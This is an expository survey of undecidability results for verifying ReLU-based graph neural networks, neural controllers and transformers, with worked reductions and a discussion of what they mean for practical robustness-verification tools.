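The graph for a halting run contains a path from a start vertex, through one vertex for each step, to an end vertex. The colour of a step vertex gives the instruction the machine is about to execute. Each step vertex also has edges to counter vertices, and the numbers of its out-neighbours with colours c₀ and c₁ are the values of the corresponding counters.

To check an instruction, the network must compare the counter values at a step vertex with those at the next one. It computes the next values by counting two-step paths. One layer counts the c₀-neighbours of every vertex, and the next layer sums these counts over out-neighbours. The sum at a step vertex is the number of two-step paths from it that end at a c₀-vertex. This equals the next value of c₀, because the next step vertex is the only out-neighbour with edges to counter vertices.

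| Step vertex | Instruction | c₀-neighbours | Two-step paths to c₀-vertices | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | add 1 to c₀ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| v₂ | add 1 to c₀ | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| v₃ | jump if c₀ = 0, otherwise subtract 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| v₄ | halt | 1 | 0 | none |

This method must pass counts from one layer to the next, so it needs uncapped ReLU. Universal satisfiability is decidable for local networks with truncated (capped) ReLU.

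Three more conditions ensure that a graph in which the network accepts every vertex contains a complete halting run:

- A start vertex has exactly one out-neighbour, a step vertex for instruction 1 with both counters at 0.
- Every other vertex has an edge to exactly one start vertex.
- A step vertex has exactly one in-neighbour, which is a start vertex or another step vertex, and exactly one out-neighbour that is a step vertex or an end vertex.

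Since a graph has at least one vertex, the second condition guarantees a start vertex, and the first guarantees that a run begins there. From there, each step vertex leads to the next. In a finite graph, this path must either reach an end vertex or return to a vertex it has already visited. A return would give that vertex a second in-neighbour, so the path reaches an end vertex. Only a halt instruction allows an end vertex, so the machine halts. The list of edges at the end of the published proof omits the edges back to the start vertex, but the formulas require them.

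The limit on in-neighbours is necessary. If instruction 1 of a machine is "if c₀ is 0, jump to instruction 1", the machine repeats it forever. A single step vertex with an edge to itself would then satisfy all the other conditions, but the network rejects it because it has two in-neighbours, the start vertex and itself.

Conversely, every halting run gives a finite graph that meets all the conditions. The run in the table needs one start vertex, four step vertices, one end vertex and four c₀-vertices. Universal satisfiability is therefore undecidable for local ReLU networks that sum over both kinds of edge (Theorem 6.18). The problem remains open for local networks that sum only over outgoing edges, which cannot enforce the limit on in-neighbours.

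### Equations or machines

The two source problems suit different acceptance conditions. When the network must accept every vertex, each step vertex can check one step of a run, so the run can have any length. In ordinary satisfiability, a local network needs to accept only one vertex, and it cannot follow a path of unlimited length from there. Equations work in this case because they encode a run of any length in a fixed number of unknowns, which the local network can check within three steps of the centre.

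Hilbert's tenth problem can also prove the result on universal satisfiability, with a small change to the local network. We add three colours, "centre", "near" and "far", and let the network accept a vertex in any of three cases:

- It has colour "centre" and passes the old test for a solution.
- It has colour "near" and an in-neighbour with colour "centre".
- It has colour "far" and an in-neighbour with colour "near".

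If the equations have a solution, we colour the root of the old tree "centre", its out-neighbours "near" and the remaining vertices "far". The network then accepts every vertex. Conversely, suppose the network accepts every vertex of some graph. A "far" vertex has a "near" in-neighbour, and a "near" vertex has a "centre" in-neighbour, so the graph contains a centre. This centre passes the old test, so the counts there solve the equations.

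## Undecidability in other ReLU-based models

Some questions about graph classifiers, controllers and transformers that use ReLU are also undecidable. Some of the proofs start from Hilbert's tenth problem, and others from problems about words, tilings or counter machines. Each proof relies on a quantity that the network's description does not limit: the size of a graph, the length of a text or the number of times the network runs. Only some of the proofs need multiplication.

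### Graph classifiers with numerical labels

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved an undecidability theorem for GNNs that classify whole graphs, two years before the paper by Benedikt and colleagues. The graphs are undirected, and their vertex labels can be any real numbers, not just 0 and 1. In each layer, a feedforward ReLU network takes as input a vertex's own features and the sum of its neighbours' features. After the last layer, the GNN adds up the features of all vertices and computes one output from the total. No algorithm can decide, given such a GNN, whether some graph makes it output 0.

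The source problem is Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a finite list of pairs of words. The question is whether one can line up pairs from the list, with repetitions, so that the first words spell the same text as the second words. Sälzer and Lange use the example

> (aab, aa), (b, abb), (ba, bb).

Taking the pairs in the order 1, 3, 1, 2 gives aab·ba·aab·b on one side and aa·bb·aa·abb on the other, and both spell aabbaaabb. A solution can be arbitrarily long, and no algorithm decides whether one exists.

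The graph for this solution has two chains of nine vertices, one for each side, with one letter per vertex. Edges connect vertices at the same position in the two chains, so the network can check that their letters agree. A third chain has one vertex for each of the four pairs, and each of these vertices has edges to the first letters of that pair's two words.

Every vertex also has a label giving its position in its chain. Inside a chain, twice a vertex's position must equal the sum of its two chain neighbours' positions. A separate ring of vertices that all have the same position would also satisfy this condition. The final sum over the graph excludes such rings by comparing the number of vertices in each chain with the position of its last vertex.

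Since the labels can be any real numbers, the threshold tests for whole numbers do not work here. Sälzer and Lange instead compute an error for each condition, which is 0 if the condition holds and positive otherwise. Adding errors expresses "and". For "or", suppose the first condition involves only labels from a fixed list of whole numbers, so that its error f is either 0 or at least 1, and suppose the second error g is never more than k. Then

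> ReLU(g − k · ReLU(1 − f))

is 0 if f is 0, and equals g if f is at least 1. A further error forces the relevant labels to come from the list.

This theorem does not imply the results of Benedikt and colleagues, because the position labels grow with the solution and a network that receives only yes/no colours has no such inputs. The converse depends on how many neighbours a vertex may have. If there is no limit, the later local proof for undirected graphs does give the basic theorem on graph classifiers. One adds an error for every label other than 0 or 1 and lets the output be

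> ReLU(1 − number of accepted vertices) + sum of all errors.

This is 0 exactly when all labels are colours and the local network accepts at least one vertex.

Sälzer and Lange's proof also works when no vertex has more than four neighbours, but this stronger result does not follow from either the local proof or the proof for networks with a readout. The local proof stores the value of a variable as a number of neighbours, so a limit of four would leave only finitely many candidate solutions. The proof for networks with a readout uses one sum over the graph to prepare another, but these graph classifiers have only the final sum.

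The undecidability depends on that final sum. Sälzer and Lange show that the question is decidable for networks that classify a single vertex when the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. They note that it is undecidable again if the specification can require a vertex adjacent to all others, since that vertex can collect the errors from the whole graph.

### A controller in a loop

Questions about a feedforward ReLU network can also be undecidable when the network runs repeatedly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies networks that control a physical system, called the plant. In each round, the network reads the plant's current state and computes a control signal. The current state and the signal together determine the next state. The reachability problem is to decide whether the system can ever get from a given set of starting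 states to a given set of target states, such as collisions. This problem is undecidable even if the plant's next state is just the network's output.

The proof translates the halting problem for two-counter machines. The state consists of three numbers, the number p of the current instruction and the values of the two counters, and one pass through the network executes one instruction. For each instruction ℓ, the network first computes a feature a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If c is the counter that the instruction uses, the following formulas then do what is needed:

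| Instruction ℓ | New p | New c |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 to c | p + a | c + a |
| subtract 1 from c, unless c is 0 | p + a | ReLU(c − a) |
| jump to instruction m if c is 0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(a − c) | c |

When a is 0, none of them changes the state. The network can therefore evaluate all instructions in parallel, add up the results and subtract the surplus copies of the old state.

In one example program, instructions 0 and 1 each add 1 to the first counter, instruction 2 subtracts 1 from it, and instruction 3 halts. The machine passes through the states (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0). In the second round, instructions 0 and 2 return the old state (1, 1, 0), while instruction 1 returns (2, 2, 0). The sum is (4, 4, 0), and subtracting the old state twice leaves the new state (2, 2, 0). The machine halts exactly when the first number in the state reaches 3.

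Schilling and Zimmermann prove undecidability for networks with only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. One hidden layer is enough if each round of the loop computes a single layer, but the number of inputs and outputs then grows with the program.

This network never has to multiply two unbounded numbers directly, because a counter machine can multiply by repeated addition and the loop gives it as many rounds as it needs. The GNNs of Benedikt and colleagues have a fixed number of layers, so they must check a product within a few steps, using many vertices at once.

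Problems about networks that run repeatedly can be undecidable even when the networks' values are bounded. Schilling and Zimmermann note that Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved this for networks with ReLU capped at 1. A number between 0 and 1 can gain digits in every round, so it can store a growing amount of data. In a GNN with truncated ReLU, the fixed number of layers limits the number of digits.

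The loop in the two-counter proof has a single starting state, so only the number of rounds is unbounded. If we allowed 1,000 rounds, we could stack 1,000 copies of the network into one feedforward ReLU network and decide whether the loop reaches the target in that time. Without a limit, we can check one round, then two, and so on. This search finds a path to the target if there is one and otherwise never ends. Problems that have such a procedure are called semi-decidable.

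Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for every plant that can be described by a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads infinitely long strings, here the binary digits of real numbers. The automaton reads the plant's old state, the control signal and the plant's new state in parallel, and accepts if the signal can take the plant from the old state to the new one. Büchi automata can also describe feedforward ReLU networks. For any fixed number of rounds, one can combine the automata for the network, the plant, the starting states and the target, and test whether the combined automaton accepts any string. The method covers plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can model adaptive cruise control.

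### Transformers that know token positions

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, represent a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a list of numbers at each position. An attention layer gives every position a weighted average of numbers from the whole text, and a feedforward network then processes the result at each position. In the satisfiability question for transformers, the length of the text is unlimited.

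Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, start from a tiling problem. An instance lists the tile types, which pairs may be placed side by side, and which may be placed one above the other. The problem is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some height, with rows of 1, 2, 3, … tiles and given first and last tiles.

The text lists the tiles row by row. To check the rules, the transformer must look up two tiles from each position, the right-hand neighbour and the tile below. The right-hand neighbour is at the next position. For a tile in row r, counting rows from 0, the tile below is r + 1 positions later. The network can work out the row because its input at position i includes i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. Its attention layers use hardmax, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score, so a layer can select the position nearest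 to a computed target. Four layers are enough for all the checks.

The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but it is decidable if the number of bits is fixed. The network can then distinguish only finitely many situations, so any very long accepted text contains a section whose removal doesn't change the answer. The shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponentially long in the size of the network.

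### Multiplying token counts by averaging

The tiling proof depends on hardmax, but practical transformers use softmax, which gives every position a positive weight. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers without positional information. The proof uses attention with equal scores, so softmax computes a plain average and the transformer's answer depends only on how often each token occurs.

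The source problem is again Hilbert's tenth problem. Each unknown has its own token, and its value is the number of times that token occurs. Suppose a text has n tokens and an end marker, with x occurrences of token a and y of token b. The transformer computes x · y in three steps:

- The first attention layer averages a feature that is 1 at every a and 0 elsewhere. Every position receives u = x/(n + 1).
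- The feedforward network computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where v is 1 at every b and 0 elsewhere. The result is u at every b and 0 elsewhere.
- The second attention layer averages this result. Every position receives x · y/(n + 1)².

The formula in the second step works only while u stays below a fixed bound, which the counts in a GNN can exceed. An average of zeros and ones never exceeds 1, so here the formula always works.

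To test whether x = y · z, the transformer must put both sides on the same scale. It multiplies x by the number of end markers, which is always 1, to get x/(n + 1)². With counts x = 6, y = 2 and z = 3, there are 12 positions, and both sides are 6/144. With x = 7, there are 13 positions, and the sides are 7/169 and 6/169.

The gap between unequal sides shrinks as the text grows, so no fixed threshold can detect it. The transformer can also compute 1/(n + 1)², by multiplying the number of end markers by itself. Two whole numbers p and q are equal exactly when p − q + 1 and q − p + 1 are both positive, and dividing by (n + 1)² does not change the signs. The transformer therefore accepts if the smaller of the two divided values is positive. In the example, x = 6 gives 1/144 for both, while x = 7 gives 2/169 and 0.

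Two attention layers are enough for every equation. Introducing a new unknown for each multiplication, as in the reduction to simple equations, keeps the degree of each equation at 2 or below, and the transformer checks all the equations in parallel. With one layer of average-hard attention, which averages over the positions with the highest score, a transformer without position information can test only Presburger formulas on the counts, so satisfiability is decidable. The paper leaves the case of one softmax layer open.

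The paper also tests softmax transformers trained to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on texts of up to 500 tokens and between 94% and 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. So ordinary training can find good approximations to polynomial comparisons, although the undecidability proof needs exact answers at every length.

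### What determines the source problem

| Model | Source problem | Unlimited quantity | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN with yes/no colours | Hilbert's tenth problem | vertices and neighbours | numbers of coloured vertices |
| Graph classifier with numerical labels | Post's correspondence problem | vertices | letters along chains |
| Controller in a loop | halting of two-counter machines | rounds | three numbers passed on each round |
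| Transformer with positions | tiling problem | length of the text | tiles in reading order |
| Transformer without positions | Hilbert's tenth problem | length of the text | numbers of tokens |

Words, tilings and machine runs have an order, and the network must be able to find the next letter, tile or state. Token positions, repeated rounds, and chains with a final check on all vertices make this possible. Each check then involves only data that are adjacent in this order.

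A transformer without positional information gives the same answer for every ordering of the text before the end marker, so it cannot determine which letter or tile comes next. Like a local GNN that has to accept only one vertex, it can still compare counts, which is enough for a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem. However, the network must then check products of two unbounded numbers.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's question

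For feedforward networks with smooth activation functions, decidability is tied to a question about the exponential function. Two common smooth activation functions are the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has a similar S-shape and rises from −1 to 1. Tarski, whose algorithm decides polynomial conditions on real numbers, asked whether there is still an algorithm when the conditions can also include the exponential function.

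Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, study feedforward networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They prove that verification of these networks is decidable exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One half of the proof translates networks into statements about exponentials. For instance, y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ. The other half needs the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

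> ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 1/2, the three terms are 0, −ln 3 and ln 1.5, which add up to −ln 2. A verification query can express σ⁻¹(x) by introducing an unknown a with σ(a) = x. For x of at least 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). A query can also express products of positive numbers, because c = a · b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. By a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, it is enough to express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), which one can build from logarithms and products.

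Isac and colleagues highlight sigmoid and tanh in their abstract, but this second half relies on NLReLU, which is much less common. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they prove only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable. Verification of these networks might be decidable even if the answer is negative.

The encoding of Hilbert's tenth problem does not carry over to these networks, even though verification queries can express products, because the unknowns are real numbers. A theorem by Alex Wilkie implies that a condition built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function holds on only finitely many points and intervals of the real line, so it cannot define the integers. Adding the sine function makes this possible, since sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer. Real arithmetic with the exponential function, sine and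 the constants π and ln 2 is undecidable.

*Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still described a positive answer to Tarski's question as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds, and Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of this result in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). Schanuel's conjecture limits the polynomial equations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Such limits matter because a numerical calculation can show that an expression is not 0, but not that it is exactly 0. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) describes only a weak version of Schanuel's conjecture as proved.

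*Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer. For deeper sigmoidal networks, its proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture. Isac and colleagues note that reachability is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks if the answer may be off by a small tolerance ε. Exact answers can be harder to obtain, even for activation functions that resemble ReLU, such as ELU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with eˣ − 1. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, exact verification with ELU is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

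## What the result means for formal verification

Benedikt and colleagues proved that no program can always correctly determine whether any graph, of whatever size, makes a given ReLU graph neural network violate a given requirement. This holds for networks with a global readout and for local networks that sum over both incoming and outgoing neighbours. The theorems allow unlimited time and memory, so faster computers would not help. For some of these networks, any verifier must run forever, give a wrong answer or answer "unknown".

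In what follows, accepting a vertex stands for the bad output, so a network is safe if it is unsatisfiable.

### Confirming safety is harder than refuting it

Searching through all graphs in order of size finds a violation if one exists, and anyone can check it by running the network on the graph found.

Suppose there were also a program that halted on every safe network and on no unsafe one. We could alternate its steps with those of the search. One of the two would always halt, so together they would decide satisfiability. Since satisfiability is undecidable, no program can confirm every safe network without also confirming an unsafe one.

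For the same reason, no certificate format can cover all safe networks. If every safe network had a certificate (a finite file that some fixed program could check), one could confirm safety by trying all files in order of length.

The wording of a requirement determines whether yes or no is easier to prove. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* gives examples for a network that classifies power plants as essential or not. In one example, the question is whether every plant classified as essential has at least three substations. A single graph can prove that the answer is no, but proving yes requires covering all graphs. In another, the question is whether a plant classified as essential can be a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 megawatts. Here a single graph can prove that the answer is yes.

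### Comparing and shrinking networks

Checking whether two networks are equivalent has the same asymmetry. If they differ, a search will find a vertex that one accepts and the other rejects. No program can confirm every equivalent pair, because it could then confirm every safe network by comparing it with a network whose output is always 0.

Quantization stores a trained network's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. *Verifying Quantized GNNs* reports experiments in which accuracy with 8-bit weights generally stayed within 1% of the original. On a benchmark of protein interactions, accuracy fell markedly only at 5 bits and below. These accuracies were measured on test graphs, and two networks with the same accuracy can still differ on other graphs.

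Pruning, which sets some weights to 0, has a related limit. If we count biases as weights, a network whose weights are all 0 outputs 0 at every vertex and accepts nothing. A network is therefore safe exactly when the smallest number of nonzero weights an equivalent network can have is 0. An algorithm that could compute this number would decide satisfiability.

### No computable limit on the size of a violation

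Testing all graphs up to some size would be enough if we knew that the smallest violating graph, if one exists, is no larger than that. The earlier example x² = 61y² + 1 and its two neighbours show how hard that graph's size is to predict. In all three equations y must be at least 1, and the last column is for the network with a readout.

| Equation | Simple equations | Smallest solution | Vertices in the smallest accepted graph |
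|---|---|---|---|
| x² = 60y² + 1 | 22 | x = 31, y = 4 | 961 |
| x² = 61y² + 1 | 23 | x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980 | 3,119,882,982,860,264,401 |
| x² = 62y² + 1 | 23 | x = 63, y = 8 | 3,969 |

For the coefficient 61, seven simple equations produce the constants 1, 1 and 0, the copies of x and y, and the squares x² and y². Another fourteen build 61y² from y² through the multiples 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, 60 and 61. Each of the five doublings takes two equations, one of them to make a copy, and each of the four additions takes one. The last two equations express x² = 61y² + 1 and y ≥ 1.

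The 23 equations have 24 variables, so the network has 24 + 46 = 70 colours. Storing only the colours of its smallest accepted graph, at one bit per colour per vertex, would take about 27 billion gigabytes. A search that stopped at a billion vertices and reported the network as safe would be wrong.

Number theory has a fast method for solving equations of this form, so networks built from them have a computable limit on the size of the graphs that need to be checked. No program can compute such a limit for ReLU networks in general, because trying all graphs up to that size would decide satisfiability.

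Let the size of a network be the number of bits needed to write it down. Undecidability implies that for every computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a satisfiable network of some size s that accepts only graphs with more than f(s) vertices. For example, f(s) could be 2ˢ or 2 raised to the power 2ˢ. For each s, there is a limit on how large the smallest accepted graph of a satisfiable network can be, because there are only finitely many networks of that size. But no program can compute such a limit for every s.

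### Safe networks without a proof

For any reasonable set of axioms, there is a safe network whose safety the axioms cannot prove, even though a mathematical proof, unlike a search, can cover infinitely many graphs at once. "Reasonable" means that the axioms are consistent, that a program can list them, and that they can prove the result of any finite calculation with whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the standard system of set theory, are generally taken to meet these conditions.

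To see why, consider a program that lists all consequences of the axioms and declares a network safe when it reaches a proof of "this network accepts nothing". These declarations are always correct. If a network declared safe did accept a vertex of some graph, the axioms would also prove that it accepts something, because running it on that graph is a finite calculation. The axioms would then be inconsistent. If every safe network had a proof, the program would confirm every safe network, which is impossible.

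Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example. Take a program that searches the consequences of ZFC for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. The universal equation turns this program into a polynomial equation, and the global construction turns the equation into a network. The network accepts some graph exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the network is safe, but proving this within ZFC would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz have written out an equation of this kind for NBG, a close relative of ZFC.

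Stronger axioms can prove the safety of a particular network when weaker axioms cannot. For example, ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so proves that the network corresponding to Peano arithmetic is safe. But the stronger system also has a network whose safety it cannot prove.

Even when a proof exists, it may be very hard to find. Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to a certain polynomial equation having no solution in natural numbers. The network built from that equation is safe, but proving it safe amounts to proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

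### What the theorem leaves possible

Satisfiability is decidable for feedforward networks with a fixed number of inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular GNN is safe. For example, the network built from x² = 2y² with y ≥ 1 is safe because the square root of 2 is irrational.

A verifier can also be sound but incomplete, meaning that it is always right when it reports that a network is safe, but it sometimes answers "unknown". For networks built from equations, one such test uses Tarski's method to check whether the equations have a solution in real numbers, since equations without a real solution have no whole-number solution either. Another checks whether the equations can hold for remainders after division by a fixed number.

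| Equation | Test with real numbers | Test with remainders |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² + 1 = 2xy | safe, since (x − y)² cannot be −1 | not needed |
| x² = 3y + 2 | unknown, since x = √2, y = 0 is a solution | safe, since no square leaves remainder 2 after division by 3 |
| x² = 2y², y ≥ 1 | unknown, since x = √2, y = 1 is a solution | unknown, since x = 0, y = m gives equal remainders after division by m |

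All three networks are safe, but neither test confirms the last one. We could add a test for irrational square roots, and then others, but the answer would still be "unknown" for some safe networks.

### Checking robustness on a given graph

Existing tools mostly check a narrower property, whether small changes to one given graph can change the network's answer. If they can't, the network is robust for that graph. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) ask whether an attacker can change the class that the network assigns to a chosen vertex by adding or deleting edges from a given list, up to a fixed budget.

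This is decidable because there are only finitely many ways to change the edges, but the number can be huge. For example, there are about 6 × 10³⁰ ways to delete ten citations from Cora, a standard benchmark of 2,708 scientific papers linked by 5,429 citations.

Finding a successful attack is NP-complete, even for one fixed network with two layers. In the proof by Lu and colleagues, vertices carry whole numbers as inputs. Suppose four vertices with the numbers −11, 3, 5 and 8 each have an edge to a vertex v, and the attacker may delete up to three of these edges. The network computes the absolute value of the sum at v as

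> ReLU(sum) + ReLU(−sum)

and changes the class of v only if this value is below 1/2. The sum is 5 at first. To make it 0, the attacker must keep the edge from −11 along with edges from numbers that add up to 11. Deleting the edge from 5 achieves this, since 3 + 8 = 11. Choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is a well-known NP-complete problem.

One way to search for attacks is to use a general-purpose solver, as the tool GNNev does in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025). GNNev introduces a yes/no variable for every edge that the attacker may change and a real variable for every feature. Constraints describe the attacker's budget and the calculation in each layer, and a final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the current one. If the solver finds that no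 values meet all the constraints, the network is robust.

GNNev starts with the last layer and uses only upper and lower bounds for that layer's input features. If the constraints already have no solution, the tool can stop. Otherwise, it adds the previous layer, which usually involves many more vertices.

RobLight, the tool by Lu and colleagues, does not use a general-purpose solver. It marks every edge the attacker could change as undetermined and calculates lower and upper bounds for each feature. Suppose a vertex has five incoming edges from vertices with the features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker may delete two of them. The sum at the vertex is then at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If such bounds show that the predicted class cannot change, RobLight has proved robustness. It also runs the network on the permitted graph closest to the original, which may reveal a successful attack. If neither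 check gives an answer, the result is "unknown", and RobLight picks an undetermined edge and repeats both checks with the edge present and with it absent. Once every edge is fixed, the checks always give an answer, so the final result is exact, but in the worst case the number of steps is exponential in the number of edges.

Lu and colleagues compared the two tools with SCIP-MPNN, an older tool that also relies on a general-purpose solver. They used four-layer networks with sum aggregation and allowed one, two, five or ten deletions. In the test that all three tools support, the attacker tries to make one particular class score higher than the current one. Each task had a time limit of 300 seconds, and the average times cover only solved tasks.

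| Dataset | Tasks | RobLight: solved, average time | GNNev: solved, average time | SCIP-MPNN: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812, 0.36 s | 7,509, 27.13 s | 8,912, 53.63 s |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222, 0.13 s | 12,193, 14.70 s | 12,935, 13.06 s |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 992, 1.17 s | 768, 18.26 s | 844, 38.93 s |

RobLight also computed how many deletions each vertex can withstand. With sum aggregation, 580 of the 2,708 papers in Cora could each be reclassified by deleting one citation. Even so, Lu and colleagues call the scalability of such systems "extremely limited". They knew of no tool with published exact results for networks larger than four layers with 32 features each.

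GNNev can handle changes to numerical inputs as well as edges. Liu and colleagues applied it to three-layer networks that detect fraud among Amazon users. One input is the length of the username, which a user can easily choose. When Liu and colleagues let only this input vary, between 1 and 10, the class changed for 29.1% of the tested vertices in a network that averages over neighbours.

For power grids, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* keeps the graph fixed and varies the numbers on its vertices and edges, such as voltages and line conductances. Its tool, GNNV, tracks a set that contains all possible features. The linear steps are exact, but the tool enlarges the set at any ReLU that could be either on or off. If the final set contains only safe outputs, the network is safe for all permitted inputs. Otherwise the result is inconclusive,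 because the unsafe outputs may come only from the enlargement. On graph classification, GNNV proved robustness to larger changes than an earlier tool, CORA, could.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

It would be a mistake to conclude from the theorem that nobody can guarantee the safety of a GNN. Designers can choose a network whose safety is easy to prove. In the social-network example, no fraudulent account should be promoted. The feature t is 1/2 for scores of at least 10 and never exceeds 1/2, and c is 1 for fraudulent accounts. Suppose the last layer computes

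> ReLU(t − c)

and the system promotes an account only if the result is at least 1/2. For a fraudulent account the result is always 0, so the requirement holds on every graph, whatever the earlier layers compute. This works for any requirement that the network itself can check at each vertex.

Many requirements are also hard to state precisely, which is a problem even where verification is decidable. Bollig notes that anyone who could specify exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one.

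There is a good case that the theorem hardly matters, because the hard networks are artificial and real graphs have limited size. The networks in the proofs are built from equations rather than trained, and they have 15 or 16 layers, compared with three or four in the robustness experiments. Benedikt and colleagues describe robustness as arguably the more realistic problem. A violation that needs 3 × 10¹⁸ vertices is also harmless in practice, since a graph with one vertex for every living person has fewer than 10¹⁰.

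The number of layers is weak evidence, however, because 15 is just the number this construction uses. Its final test checks several equations between whole numbers in four layers, but two are enough, because one ReLU can test whether all the differences are 0. This reduces the total to 13, and it may be possible to remove more. The theorem does not give a depth below which the problem becomes decidable.

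A dishonest supplier could combine a normal network with the one for x² = 60y² + 1, so that the result accepts whatever either of them accepts. If the normal network is safe, the combined network gives a bad output on certain graphs with 961 vertices and on no smaller graph. Many real graphs are larger than that, but the number of coloured graphs with 961 vertices has more than 297,000 digits, so searching through all of them is impractical. An expert who recognised the equation could still find the violation at once.

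A size limit therefore makes the problem decidable but not easy. Current tools are also far from solving it. RobLight and GNNev check only one graph and a limited set of changes to it, while a social network gains accounts and connections every day. For ReLU networks in use today, the computation required for the finite problems limits verification more than undecidability does. The theorem matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee without a size limit, because it shows that no general tool can provide one.

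### What to fix before checking

A verifier should first decide which graphs the guarantee must cover. These could be a given graph with a list of possible changes, or all graphs up to a certain number of vertices. For local networks with yes/no colours, limiting the number of neighbours each vertex has also makes the problem decidable, although Sälzer proves that it remains very hard. With a readout, limiting neighbours alone still leaves infinitely many cases, because the output depends on the whole graph.

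The number format also matters, because a proof for exact arithmetic may fail on real hardware. For example, the safe network for x² = 2y² with y ≥ 1 can accept a false solution when it runs on 8-bit numbers capped at 127. For x = 12 and y = 9, x² is 144 and 2y² is 162, but both become 127. The network accepts this false solution if the hardware adds the two copies of y² before subtracting x², but rejects it if the subtraction comes first. A verifier must therefore account for the order of additions as well as the number of bits. A fixed format also makes satisfiability over all graphs decidable, though with a readout the problem is too hard to solve for large networks.

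Finally, the verifier should check which vertices each layer uses and how it combines their features. The networks in the Cora experiments sum over incoming neighbours only and have no readout. Reversing every edge turns them into outgoing-only local networks, for which satisfiability over all directed graphs is decidable when the inputs are yes/no colours. Treating citations as undirected edges would instead put the networks in a class for which satisfiability is undecidable.

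The undecidability theorems for GNNs concern networks that aggregate with sums, so networks that take an average or a maximum need a separate analysis. The choice of aggregation also affects how hard it is to check a single graph. When changing the prediction to any other class counted as a successful attack, GNNev solved 8,122 of the 10,832 Cora tasks with sums, in 23 seconds on average. With maxima it solved 7,092, in 94 seconds on average.
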